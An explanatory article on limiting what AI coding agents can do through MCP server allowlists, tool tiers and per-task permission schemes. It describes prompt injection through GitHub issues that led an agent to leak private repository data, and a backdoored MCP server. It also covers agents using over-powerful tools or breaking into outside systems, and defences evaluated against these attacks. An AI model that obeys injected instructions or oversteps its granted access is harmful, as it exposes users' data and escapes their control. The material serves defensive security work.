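# Tiered tool access and MCP server allowlists for AI coding agents

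## What can a coding agent do, and what does an MCP server add?

An AI coding agent is a language model run in a loop that reads and edits code, runs commands and calls tools to finish a programming task. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor are examples. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, lets agents also use tools from outside programs called MCP servers. These tools might give an agent access to an issue tracker or a company database.

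Tiered tool access and MCP server allowlists are two ways to limit what an agent can do. A tier is a named level of access, such as "read only" or "edit and test", that fixes which tools an agent may use regardless of its task. A server allowlist names the MCP servers an agent may connect to and blocks the rest. The main alternative to tiers is the per-task restriction, a set of permissions that a person or program draws up for one job and discards when the job ends. The choice between tiers and per-task restrictions depends on where an agent's capabilities come from.

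### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a web shop charges one cent too much on discounted orders. The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the work on the machine. It sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here the first call searches the code for the word "discount". The harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

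The model picks a file from the search result and calls the tool that reads it. The code rounds each line of an order before adding the lines up. The model calls the editing tool with a corrected version, then the shell tool with the command that runs the tests. The harness may pause here, because a common set of rules lets an agent read freely but requires the developer's consent before it runs a command. Two tests fail, the harness returns the error messages, and the model revises its edit. When the tests pass, the model writes a closing message that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

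The harness checked everything the model did to the machine, so that check is the obvious place to put a restriction. But it works on a tool's name and arguments, and some names tell you very little about what the tool can do. A file-reading tool only reads files, while a shell tool runs any command the model writes, with the permissions of the developer's account. The same shell tool that ran the tests could delete a directory or send a saved password to another machine. Even with no MCP server connected, an agent with a shell and no sandbox (an operating-system or virtual-machine boundary that limits the files and network a process can reach) can therefore do most of what the developer can do at the keyboard.

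### What happens when a developer connects a server

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes MCP's three parts. The host is the application that contains the other parts; for a coding agent, that is the harness. The host creates one client for each server, and the client carries messages to and from it. The server offers the tools. By design, a server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host is responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. However, the separation between servers does not extend to the model's context. The model reads results from every connected server in one conversation and can copy what one server returned into the arguments of a call to another.

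MCP servers can be local or remote, and the two carry different security risks. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Connecting a local server therefore runs its author's code on the developer's machine. Without a sandbox, that code has the developer's permissions and can use them even if the model never calls one of the server's tools. A remote server runs elsewhere and receives requests over HTTP. It cannot directly access the developer's disk, but anything the model includes in a call leaves the machine. According to the overview from Model Context Protocol, a local server typically serves a single client, while a remote one typically serves many.

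Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the two main messages for using a server's tools. The client sends `tools/list` to request the server's catalogue. It sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result.

Suppose the developer connects the company's issue tracker so that the agent can read the customer complaint behind the one-cent bug. The server returns a catalogue with an entry such as `read_issue`, which includes a plain-English description and a schema (a formal statement of the arguments, here an issue number). The harness puts the entry into the model's context, which is the model's only source of information about the tool. By default, Claude Code lists the names of the tools and lets the model search for the ones it needs, according to Anthropic's documentation. The loop then runs as before, except that the server, an outside program,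 does part of the work. The model writes a call to `read_issue`, the client sends it, the server fetches the complaint, and the harness adds the text to the conversation.

Text from outsiders enters the model's context at two points in this sequence. The first is the tool descriptions, which the server's author wrote and the model may read before it calls any tool. The second is the results, which can contain words from anyone, including the customer who filed the complaint. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges in a March post on its site. Attackers and careless server authors have already caused incidents through prompt injection and other means.

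A server may add or drop tools at any time after the developer connects it, and should notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. The latest revision of the standard no longer lets a server vary the list from one connection to the next, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) classes as a major change. The list may still depend on the credential sent with the request. A server can therefore show fewer tools to a caller with a narrower credential, but it cannot shorten the list just because a task is small. Anyone who wants a shorter list for one job must issue a narrower credential for that job, or have the harness or a gateway (a proxy between agents and servers) filter the list.

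### Where the credentials sit

An issue tracker usually requires a key, so some program has to hold one. A local MCP server usually gets the key from environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. In Claude Code, the developer can set the key in the command that adds the server. For a remote server, the client holds an access token and sends it with its HTTP requests. The model doesn't need to see the key or token, but its successful tool calls carry whatever authority that credential has. If the key is in a configuration file that the developer's account can read, an agent with an unconfined shell may be able to read it too.

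Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the current revision of the standard on 28 July 2026, and WorkOS (2026), a login software vendor, still described it as current in September. Products take time to adopt a new revision. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, describes support as still rolling out across the Claude products.

The most important rule on authorization is that it is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers servers reached over HTTP, and for those that do support it the procedure builds on OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in and allow access" screens on the web:

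1. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and points to an authorization server, the service that can vouch for the user.
2. The client opens a browser page there, and the user signs in and approves the access.
3. The client receives a token made out for this one MCP server and includes it in every later request.
4. The server must check that the token was meant for it, and must reject any other.

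A server that calls another service on the user's behalf needs a separate token for that service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing along the token it received from the client. Among other stricter rules, the July revision requires clients to check which authorization server a reply came from, when that information is present, and forbids them from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. Tabata (2026) observes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the relationships involved can cross several systems and organizations, and both rules respond to that.

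A token also carries scopes, labels such as `files:read` that define what its holder may do. Clients should request only the scopes they need, but scopes tend to accumulate. If a call needs more than the token allows, the server can refuse it and name the missing scope, and the client should then request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one. An agent that needed write access once may well still have it later, when it is only reading.

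Authorization establishes that a client may act for a user at a server, within certain scopes. The client decides whether to make a particular call, such as deleting issue 4521. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, there *should* be a human able to deny a tool call, and clients *should* show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. In standards of this kind, "should", unlike "must", allows departures for good reason, so a harness that runs every call without asking the user can still conform.

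### Do a tool's own labels bind anyone?

A server can attach labels to its tools, which the standard calls annotations. There are four that describe behaviour, each either true or false.

| Label | What it claims | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
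| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or content | True |

A client that honours the cautious defaults treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous. But labels don't restrict what a tool can do, so a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The only firm requirement is that clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. According to Model Context Protocol, the compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

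That makes the labels useful mainly inside an organization that runs its own servers and can vouch for them. There, a harness can skip confirmation for read-only tools and require it for destructive ones. For a server from the internet, the label comes from someone the organization doesn't know. Most clients don't distinguish between these cases and treat any server the user installed as one the user trusts. A label on a single tool also can't capture what the tool makes possible in combination with others. For example, a tool that searches email is riskier in a session that can also send messages out.

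### Choosing a server and choosing its tools

All these limits rest on the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave its classic form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires, chiefly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle does not specify how broadly to define an agent's job. An agent assigned to fix the one-cent bug needs one folder, the test command and a single customer complaint. An agent that serves as the web shop's coding agent needs much more, and on most days it will hold some excess authority, meaning access that its current task does not require. Much of the argument between per-task restrictions and tiers is about which definition of the job to use.

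Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems base access on permission rather than exclusion. This means using an allowlist, which permits only what is on it, instead of a denylist, which permits everything except what is on it. If someone forgets an allowlist entry, they soon find out because a legitimate request is blocked, but a missing denylist entry can go unnoticed because it allows a request that should have been refused.

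For MCP, such a list can apply to servers and to the individual tools they offer. Suppose the issue tracker's server offers `read_issue`, `search_issues` and `delete_issue`, and the agent fixing the bug needs only the first two. If the list covers only servers, approving this one also lets the agent delete the company's issues, while refusing it keeps the agent from reading the bug report. A second list, of allowed tools, can leave out `delete_issue`. The harness or a gateway can enforce that list by withholding the tool from the model or refusing calls to it. The token can also lack the scope for deletion, in which case the server itself refuses the call.

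The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, recommends separating write access from read access and cites a GitHub setup as an example. GitHub's agentic workflows run their MCP server in read-only mode, send changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and use a gateway allowlist to limit which tools the agent sees. GitHub also offers a read-only mode to users generally, and Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% turn it on.

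Choosing tools by name works well when each tool does one thing, but poorly for a tool like `execute_sql`, an example in the Model Context Protocol specification that takes a database query as free text. One query looks up an order and another may erase the table, but both use the same tool name, so a rule based on names allows both or blocks both. Shell commands pose the same problem. To allow reading but not deleting, someone has to inspect each query or connect the server with a database account that cannot delete.

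### The usual starting point

Most developers face none of these restrictions when they start. A Claude Code user can add a remote server by giving its web address or a local one by giving the command that starts it, and Anthropic explains how to adapt setup instructions written for other products. Anthropic advises users to verify that they trust a server before connecting it. When a shared code repository defines servers in its configuration file, Claude Code holds them back until the user approves them, and a freshly copied repository cannot approve its own. This approval requirement protects users from servers somebody else chose but does not limit which servers they add themselves.

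Companies can limit which MCP servers developers use. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes a policy that controls whether MCP servers can run at all in Copilot products. GitHub recommends that companies keep servers enabled and, "if necessary", restrict users to an approved list. Until an administrator creates that list, each developer decides which servers the agent may use.

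## What can go wrong if an agent may use any server and any tool?

An agent with no limits on its servers and tools can do harm in five ways, which differ in where the trouble starts:

- The server is malicious, or becomes so.
- An honest server returns text that an attacker wrote.
- An honest server offers more tools than the work needs.
- A code repository brings its own server definitions.
- The agent oversteps with no attacker involved.

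*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, listing 23 kinds of attack. It assigns each one to a kind of attacker, so it doesn't cover an agent that oversteps on its own.

### A server that turns malicious

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` was secretly giving its developer a copy of every email it sent. The server was a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. It had the same name as Postmark's official server and reused its code. According to Koi, 15 versions worked as advertised before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put a hidden recipient on each message. Postmark said that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own server on npm before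 the incident.

The backdoor is well established. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also records that version 1.0.16 turned malicious. The damage is much less certain. Koi guessed from 1,500 weekly downloads that about 300 organizations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, with the first upload on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September. By those dates, all the clean versions came out within two days, which fits poorly with Koi's account of a tool that had become part of developers' daily work.

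The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. That stopped new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail until users removed them. Users also had to replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email.

No check on the tool call would have caught this. The model called the tool to send an email, and the server's code added the extra recipient after the harness had checked the call, so the tool's name and arguments looked normal. Reading the code of version 1.0.15 before approving it would not have helped either, because an approval can stay in effect after the code changes.

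### An honest server that returns hostile text

GitHub's own MCP server lets an agent read issues (bug reports and requests) and propose code changes. Anyone can write an issue in a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a user asked an agent only to look at the open issues in their public repository, and one of those issues led the agent to publish information from the user's private repositories, including their salary and plans to move abroad.

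This was a demonstration on a test account. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that even users who keep the prompts gain little unless they check the details every time.

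GitHub (2025) later added two protections. The first, on by default, strips invisible characters and hidden markup from issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), but visible instructions still get through. The second, an optional "lockdown mode", hides content in public repositories from people who lack permission to change the code. This blocks content from most strangers, including their bug reports, which is why DevClass had called an earlier, similar proposal crude. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), lockdown mode also had a flaw. When one server handled several users over HTTP, it ran the lockdown checks for all of them with the first user's credentials.

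### The confused deputy

Security specialists call the agent in this demonstration a confused deputy, meaning a program that holds authority from one party and uses it to do what another wants. The attacker had no access to the private repositories, but the agent did because GitHub's server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The attacker only had to get the model to read their text. GitHub's access checks worked correctly but did not stop the attack, because each request carried the credentials of someone entitled to read the files.

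The same confusion makes incidents hard to investigate. Defra's *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the British environment department, warns that GitHub's audit logs attribute an agent's actions to the human user. If an agent deletes a branch, the log looks the same whether the user asked for the deletion or an attacker did. Defra therefore tells departments to log prompts and tool calls on the client side. It also recommends read-only access by default.

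An MCP server can be a confused deputy too. Some servers log in to a service once, keep the authorization, and accept calls from any program that can reach them. Huang, Dai and colleagues looked for this in 6,137 servers (*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, 2026). They traced each server's code from tool calls to sensitive operations, checked whether anything along the way tied the authorization to the caller, and ran some servers to confirm the results. In 2,846 servers (46.4%), authorization was missing, cached or reused.

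That figure probably overstates how many servers a stranger could abuse. A local server that communicates only with the harness that launched it has one caller, and keeping that caller logged in is normal. The danger arises when the server listens on a network or several agents share it.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the demonstration, Simon Willison calls the combination behind it a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Each is common in programming work. In the web shop from the earlier example, the agent might query the customer database, read a customer's complaint, and open a pull request in a public repository. An attacker could write a complaint that includes instructions to copy the database into the pull request. The theft fails if any one of the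 three conditions is missing.

GitHub's server supplies all three alone, but they can also come from different servers that nobody reviewed together. Acharya and Gupta give the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, neither of which is malicious. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states more generally that whoever manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all its loaded tools. The risk therefore depends on everything the agent can use in one session. A coding agent with an unconfined shell and a network connection can already read private files and send them out, so a single hostile web page or text file is enough to add the third element. Invariant Labs proposes to prevent the combination on GitHub with a rule that limits each session to one repository.

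The trifecta explains data theft, but an attacker may also want to delete a branch or slip a vulnerability into the code. Either attack requires only hostile text and a tool with write access, so an agent with no access to the internet or to secrets could still carry it out.

### More tools than the work needs

GitHub has documented surplus tools in its own MCP server, which groups tools into sets. Until late 2025, a user who wanted only the two tools that read files and pull requests had to load two sets containing 27 tools. GitHub fixed this by letting users select individual tools by name.

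GitHub reported no harm from the 25 surplus tools and presented the change mainly as a way to save space in the model's context. It found that loading 3 to 10 of the most used tools, instead of all the default sets, reduced the space tools took by about 60–90%. But surplus tools also give the model authority it doesn't need. They normally go unused, but the model can still call them when it makes a mistake or reads a hostile issue.

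Servers tend to accumulate permissions they don't need. *MCP-38* describes how new features are added with additional permissions, which nobody removes when a feature disappears. Tools have also become more powerful. Acharya and Gupta cite a study by Stein of 177,436 tools, which found that the share able to change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

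### Servers that arrive with a repository

A repository's configuration file can define MCP servers, so a developer who downloads a stranger's code may also download settings for servers the stranger chose. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported flaws in Claude Code that meant opening an untrusted repository could run an attacker's commands on the developer's machine or send the attacker the developer's Anthropic API key. Their employer, the security company Check Point, says this could happen before the user had consented to anything, and that one stolen key could expose files shared by a whole team.

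ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* rates the severity of the MCP configuration flaw at 8.7 out of 10 and the key theft flaw at 5.3. Check Point worked with Anthropic on the fixes, and Forkast reports that Claude Code version 2.0.65 included patches for both.

The patches left open how well a user's consent protects against attack. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* covers later research by Adversa AI on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Once the user accepts a single dialog, all four start helper programs specified in the project's files. In most cases, "yes" is preselected, so a developer who presses Enter out of habit in a malicious project can start the attacker's program before the model makes its first tool call.

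A hostile definition can also get in through the agent. Forkast describes a flaw in Windsurf, another coding tool, that OX Security disclosed in April 2026. Prompt injection could change the tool's local MCP configuration and register a malicious server, with no further action by the user. A list of approved servers therefore gives little protection if the agent can edit the file that holds it.

### An agent that oversteps with no attacker

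In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during security evaluations.

An agent doing ordinary office work may also have the chance to use more power than it needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) uses a benchmark of 544 scenarios, each with six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. Three of the tools go through the normal personnel workflow, which validates the change, notifies people and keeps a log. The other three are much more powerful than the task requires. They can, for instance, bypass the workflow and edit the employee database directly, or use master credentials to change every company directory.

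The benchmark also reproduces a common reason for picking the wrong tool. A standard tool may return an error before it works, while the powerful tools always work. An agent that responds to an error by trying the next tool on its list could finish this small clerical job with master credentials. The user gets the requested change, so the way the agent made it may go unnoticed.

### How much access do real servers have?

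The cases show what can happen, and several research teams have tried to measure how common the conditions for it are. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, downloaded the source code of 2,562 servers from a marketplace called MCP Market. They searched it automatically for calls to functions that touch sensitive resources, without running the servers:

| Resource | Servers with such calls | Share of 2,562 |
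|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| Operating system, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

Roughly half of the servers that Li and colleagues studied contain code that accesses the operating system, and a local server without a sandbox runs that code with the developer's permissions. Li and colleagues also conclude that servers frequently have excessive privileges, but these counts cannot show that, because the study measured what servers can do without determining what each one needed to do. A server for an online issue tracker, for example, has to use the network.

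The study also claims that less popular servers are riskier, but this looks like a mistake. It attributes 1,837 "API calls" to servers with at most 10 stars on GitHub, far more than to any other group. The totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so they must count servers, not calls, and most servers have few stars. The shares point the other way, with operating-system calls appearing in 45% of the servers with at most 10 stars, 68% of those with 101 to 1,000, and 43 of the 47 with 1,001 to 10,000. Popularity may indicate whether other people have looked at the code, but it does not mean that a server can do less.

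The best-known figures on credentials come from Astrix, a company that sells credential management for AI agents. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) had a language model read the README files (the introductory instructions) of 5,205 repositories. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. According to the analysis, 88% of servers need credentials. About 53% use long-lived static keys or tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. The model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4%, and Skverer warns that the 88% is probably inaccurate. The figures are reliable enough to show that static keys are far more common than OAuth in setup instructions, but too imprecise to establish the exact difference.

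Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives one reason for the imbalance. Many of the services behind MCP servers do not support OAuth, so the user has to give the server a long-lived key. The key often grants broad access, which stays the same whether the agent is reading one issue or reorganizing the whole tracker.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined live servers instead of instructions. The researchers found candidates through search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one an MCP greeting, which 7,973 answered correctly. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone without a credential, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used static keys. The OAuth share is much higher than in Skverer's study for Astrix, but Zhou and colleagues looked at what a client needs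 to access a server, while Skverer looked mainly at what a server needs to access the service behind it.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Counts of such servers go out of date quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 464 live servers in one scan in July 2026, and three days later 193 of them were gone.

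### Which of these harms could a tier or an allowlist reduce?

| Where the harm starts | What a tier could do | What a server allowlist could do |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious server | Little, because a local server's code runs whichever of its tools the agent may call | Keep out servers that nobody has approved |
| Hostile text from an honest server | Withhold private data, write access or the way out | Little, because the server is probably on the list |
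| Surplus tools | Withhold them | Nothing, unless it also lists individual tools |
| Server defined in a repository | Little, because the server starts before any tool call | Block it, if the harness checks the list before starting anything |
| Agent that oversteps | Limit the tools within its reach | Limit the outside systems within its reach |

Allowlists and tiers depend on people choosing well what to allow. An allowlist would have stopped `postmark-mcp` only if its maintainer had checked with Postmark, because the name matched the official server's. A tier that gives every developer's agent a shell and open network access restricts very little.

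Tool tiers and server allowlists cannot prevent some harms. An agent can misuse a tool that its tier allows on a server that its company approved, for instance by putting a secret into a pull request that it was supposed to open. The two measures also don't fix the servers themselves. If a remote server accepts calls from anyone, or a thief copies a static key from a configuration file, the attacker can call the server without going through the harness, so the harness's rules won't stop the call.

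## How do restrictions set for each task work?

Suppose the web shop's developer types "fix the failing test and open a pull request". Before the agent can act, a person or a program has to turn that request into permissions. A person can approve each tool call as it comes up, or a planner can assign tools to the steps of a fixed plan. Software can also derive a policy from the wording of the request, or adjust the available tools at every step.

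These methods differ most in when the restrictions are set. Outside text cannot alter a policy that is finished before the agent reads it, but whoever writes the policy that early knows little about what the task will require.

### Five levels of privilege

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of the research, distinguish five levels at which a designer can narrow an agent's access. For the failing test, a careful permission set might look like this:

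| Level | What it limits | For the failing test |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools the agent has | File search, reading, editing, the test command and pull requests, but no email or customer database |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No pull request until the tests pass |
| Argument | What the tool may act on | Edits in the pricing folder only, and a pull request in this repository only |
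| Data | How much of a result the model receives | Test output without passwords or keys |
| Delegation | What a helper agent inherits | No editing tool for a helper that only looks for the cause |

Surapani and colleagues point out that limiting only which tools an agent has leaves each remaining tool as powerful as before. Limits on a tool's arguments can also be weaker than they look. The test command, for example, runs the code that the agent has just edited, so an agent that may edit and test can run whatever the model writes unless a sandbox confines it.

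The request also doesn't specify which tools the agent needs, and the developer can't settle this in advance because finding the cause of the failure is part of the job. The fault may be in the shop's code, or the test may expect an outdated price. Correcting the test requires write access to the test folder, which would also let the agent make the test pass by weakening it. If the test fails only on the build server, the agent needs that server's logs and perhaps its configuration. A missing package would require network access. Even "open a pull request" involves pushing a branch, which the developer didn't mention.

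### A person approves each call

With per-call approval, the harness asks for the user's consent before every call, including those that don't run commands. The user decides on each call as it comes up, so nobody has to predict what the task needs. If the agent needs the build configuration, the user sees the request at that moment and can ask why.

By then, however, the agent has read the repository and the test output, and the user has to notice if a hostile instruction in either produced the call. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the user would have to check. Of the 100 office, travel, banking and shopping tasks in its benchmark, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Some arguments were values the user had never specified, such as an amount computed from a bank balance.

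Approving each action is harder with a coding agent. Five rounds of editing and testing can produce ten approval prompts, and the test command looks the same each time even though the code it runs has changed. Users tire of the prompts and start approving everything. Surapani and colleagues would reserve human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as payments, deletions and deployments, and they stress that approval depends on a short description the user can review.

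### A plan assigns tools to steps

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design called plan-then-execute. A planner, usually a capable language model, reads the user's request and writes a list of steps before the agent reads any outside material. An executor then carries out the steps, and the surrounding software gives it only the tool for the current one. In the paper's example, the agent calculates a cost and then emails the result. It has no email tool during the calculation, so an injected instruction can't make it send anything then. A person or a second model can also check the plan before it starts.

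The plan fixes the sequence of actions but not the data that passes between them. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that looks up a company report online and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't add a step but can get a phishing message into the planned email. In the web shop, a hostile comment in a source file couldn't add an email step, but it could influence the code in the planned pull request.

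Debugging is also hard to plan in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last one. A planner that has not seen the test output can only guess which file to edit. Del Rosario and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid plan is a problem when it is wrong, and describe loops in which the planner revises it after a failure. But a planner that reads the error message has read text from the repository, so the new plan lacks the protection of being made before the planner saw any untrusted text. One remedy they discuss is a second, isolated model that reads the untrusted material and passes on only data in a strict format.

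AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to prompt injection while they do office-style tasks, includes a simpler version of this idea as one of its standard defences. The model chooses its tools for the whole task before it reads any outside text. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran this defence with GPT-4o. It cut the share of successful attacks from 24.3% to 4.6%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 71.1% to 62.8%. A likely reason is that the model sometimes left out a tool it later needed.

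### Software derives a policy from the request

An OAuth scope can let an agent make bank transfers, but it doesn't say that this transfer should be $100 to Bob. Finer scopes help only so far, because the right amount may depend on a balance that the agent has yet to look up. Sharma and colleagues built a system called PAuth that treats the request itself as the permission:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and a proxy sends it to the connected MCP servers.
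2. A language model on each server translates the text into a short program. This model has no access to outside data, so text on a web page can't influence it.
3. Ordinary software extracts a "slice" from the program, which is the exact call that the server should expect, with a formula for each argument and any conditions.
4. Each server signs the values it returns, along with a record of how it produced them, so the agent can't alter them unnoticed.
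5. When a call arrives, software on the receiving server recomputes the arguments and compares them. If they don't match, it asks the user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance if the balance exceeds $1,000. The card company's server returns a signed balance of $1,200. The bank then accepts a payment of $300 to the card account. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, the bank asks the user first.

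To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo with shopping tasks and 634 calls that departed from the user's request. These calls changed an amount or recipient, used a tool that the task didn't involve, or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634. Ordinary tool-level permissions would have let through every call that used the right tool with the wrong arguments. PAuth stops a call by asking the user about it, so a careless user could still approve it.

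Results for legitimate tasks depend heavily on wording. PAuth let 71 of 100 tasks run without a question in their original form, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the vague ones. One original asked the agent to "check and update my rent payment", and the rewritten version added the new amount. The system assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the user has read it carefully. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each server's operator has to pay for that server's translation.

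None of the tasks involved programming, where PAuth would probably lose much of its advantage. If a model has to compose a tool argument, such as corrected code or a pull request description, PAuth treats the value as unpredictable and asks the user about it. PAuth could work out the repository and target branch from a precise request, but if it controlled the editing tool, the developer would still have to approve each edit.

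### A filter adapts at every step

AgenTRIM, the system that Betser and colleagues propose, decides during the work. Before deployment, it runs each tool to check what the tool does and replaces the original description with one based on that behaviour. It then labels the tools that only read as low risk and those that change something as high risk. At each step, a filter looks at the calls that the model proposes:

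- If all of them are low risk, every low-risk tool stays available.
- If all of them are high risk, only the proposed tools stay available.
- If the model proposes both kinds, only the low-risk tools stay available and the other calls have to wait.

A second language model, the judge, then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives only a short status summary, not the agent's reasoning. Another component writes this summary from the user's request, the calls so far and their results. AgenTRIM therefore sets its policy after reading untrusted text, and a hostile tool result could in principle affect the summary.

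The judge matters more than the filter once an attacker controls the model. If the hijacked model proposes only a money transfer, the filter leaves just that tool available, and only the judge can stop the call. When Betser and colleagues removed the judge, more attacks succeeded.

They compared AgenTRIM with AgentDojo's standard defences, using GPT-4o and the benchmark's most effective attack wording:

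| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Tools chosen once at the start | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| User's request repeated to the model | 11.9% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

AgenTRIM's gain in completed tasks probably doesn't come from narrower permissions, since repeating the request, which restricts nothing, did slightly better. AgenTRIM's status summaries may help in the same way, by keeping the model on its task, and completion fell without them. On the smaller GPT-4o-mini, AgenTRIM still cut successful attacks from 35.9% to 2.9%, but completion without an attack fell from 67.4% to 66.0%. All of these models are older, and the attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones, not written to fool AgenTRIM's judge.

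AgenTRIM did worse than its overall figure in the tasks that used Slack, a workplace chat program. In those tasks, 12.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.0% when the model chose its tools once at the start. Most of the successes came from a single injection that asked the agent to visit a website. AgenTRIM classes visiting a website as reading, so it left the tool available and didn't consult the judge. This label is too lenient for a coding agent, because a web request can also send out private data.

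A shell doesn't fit either the low-risk or the high-risk label well, because it can both read and change things. Labeling it low-risk would let all its commands bypass the judge, while labeling it high-risk would send most searches and test runs to the judge. Those extra checks would add to the overhead of AgenTRIM, which already took about 1.85 times as long as the unprotected agent and cost about twice as much.

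### Permissions that grow and shrink

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes expanding an agent's access during a task instead of estimating the task's needs in advance. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more within an outer limit, the envelope, that its owner has set. Each addition is a temporary lease that draws by the minute on a budget, which refills over time. A ceiling forbids certain combinations regardless of the budget, including untrusted input, sensitive data and an outgoing channel together in one session. The component that issues credentials enforces these rules outside the model.

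Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

price = power × 1 / (1 − φ)

The proposal's example assigns a power of 1 to reading, 3 to writing and 9 to administration, and adds these up over everything the agent holds above its baseline. φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session contains. The multiplier is 1.5 when the session contains one of the three elements above and 3 when it contains two, and the system refuses the third.

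Parkinson and colleagues apply this to an agent that has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline access includes public issues, so the session already contains untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outgoing channel, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, gets write access for another six, and then gives up both permissions. This uses 93 units, including the surcharge. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. The agent can look at the code before it works out what the vague request involves.

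In a second scenario, an injected instruction makes the agent collect private code to publish. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks a ninth. The ceiling blocks the public pull request, even after the private access expires, because the session still counts as containing sensitive data.

These figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea. The protection also works only if every credential passes through the issuer. If the agent's shell can read a GitHub key, the agent can use that key without going through the issuer.

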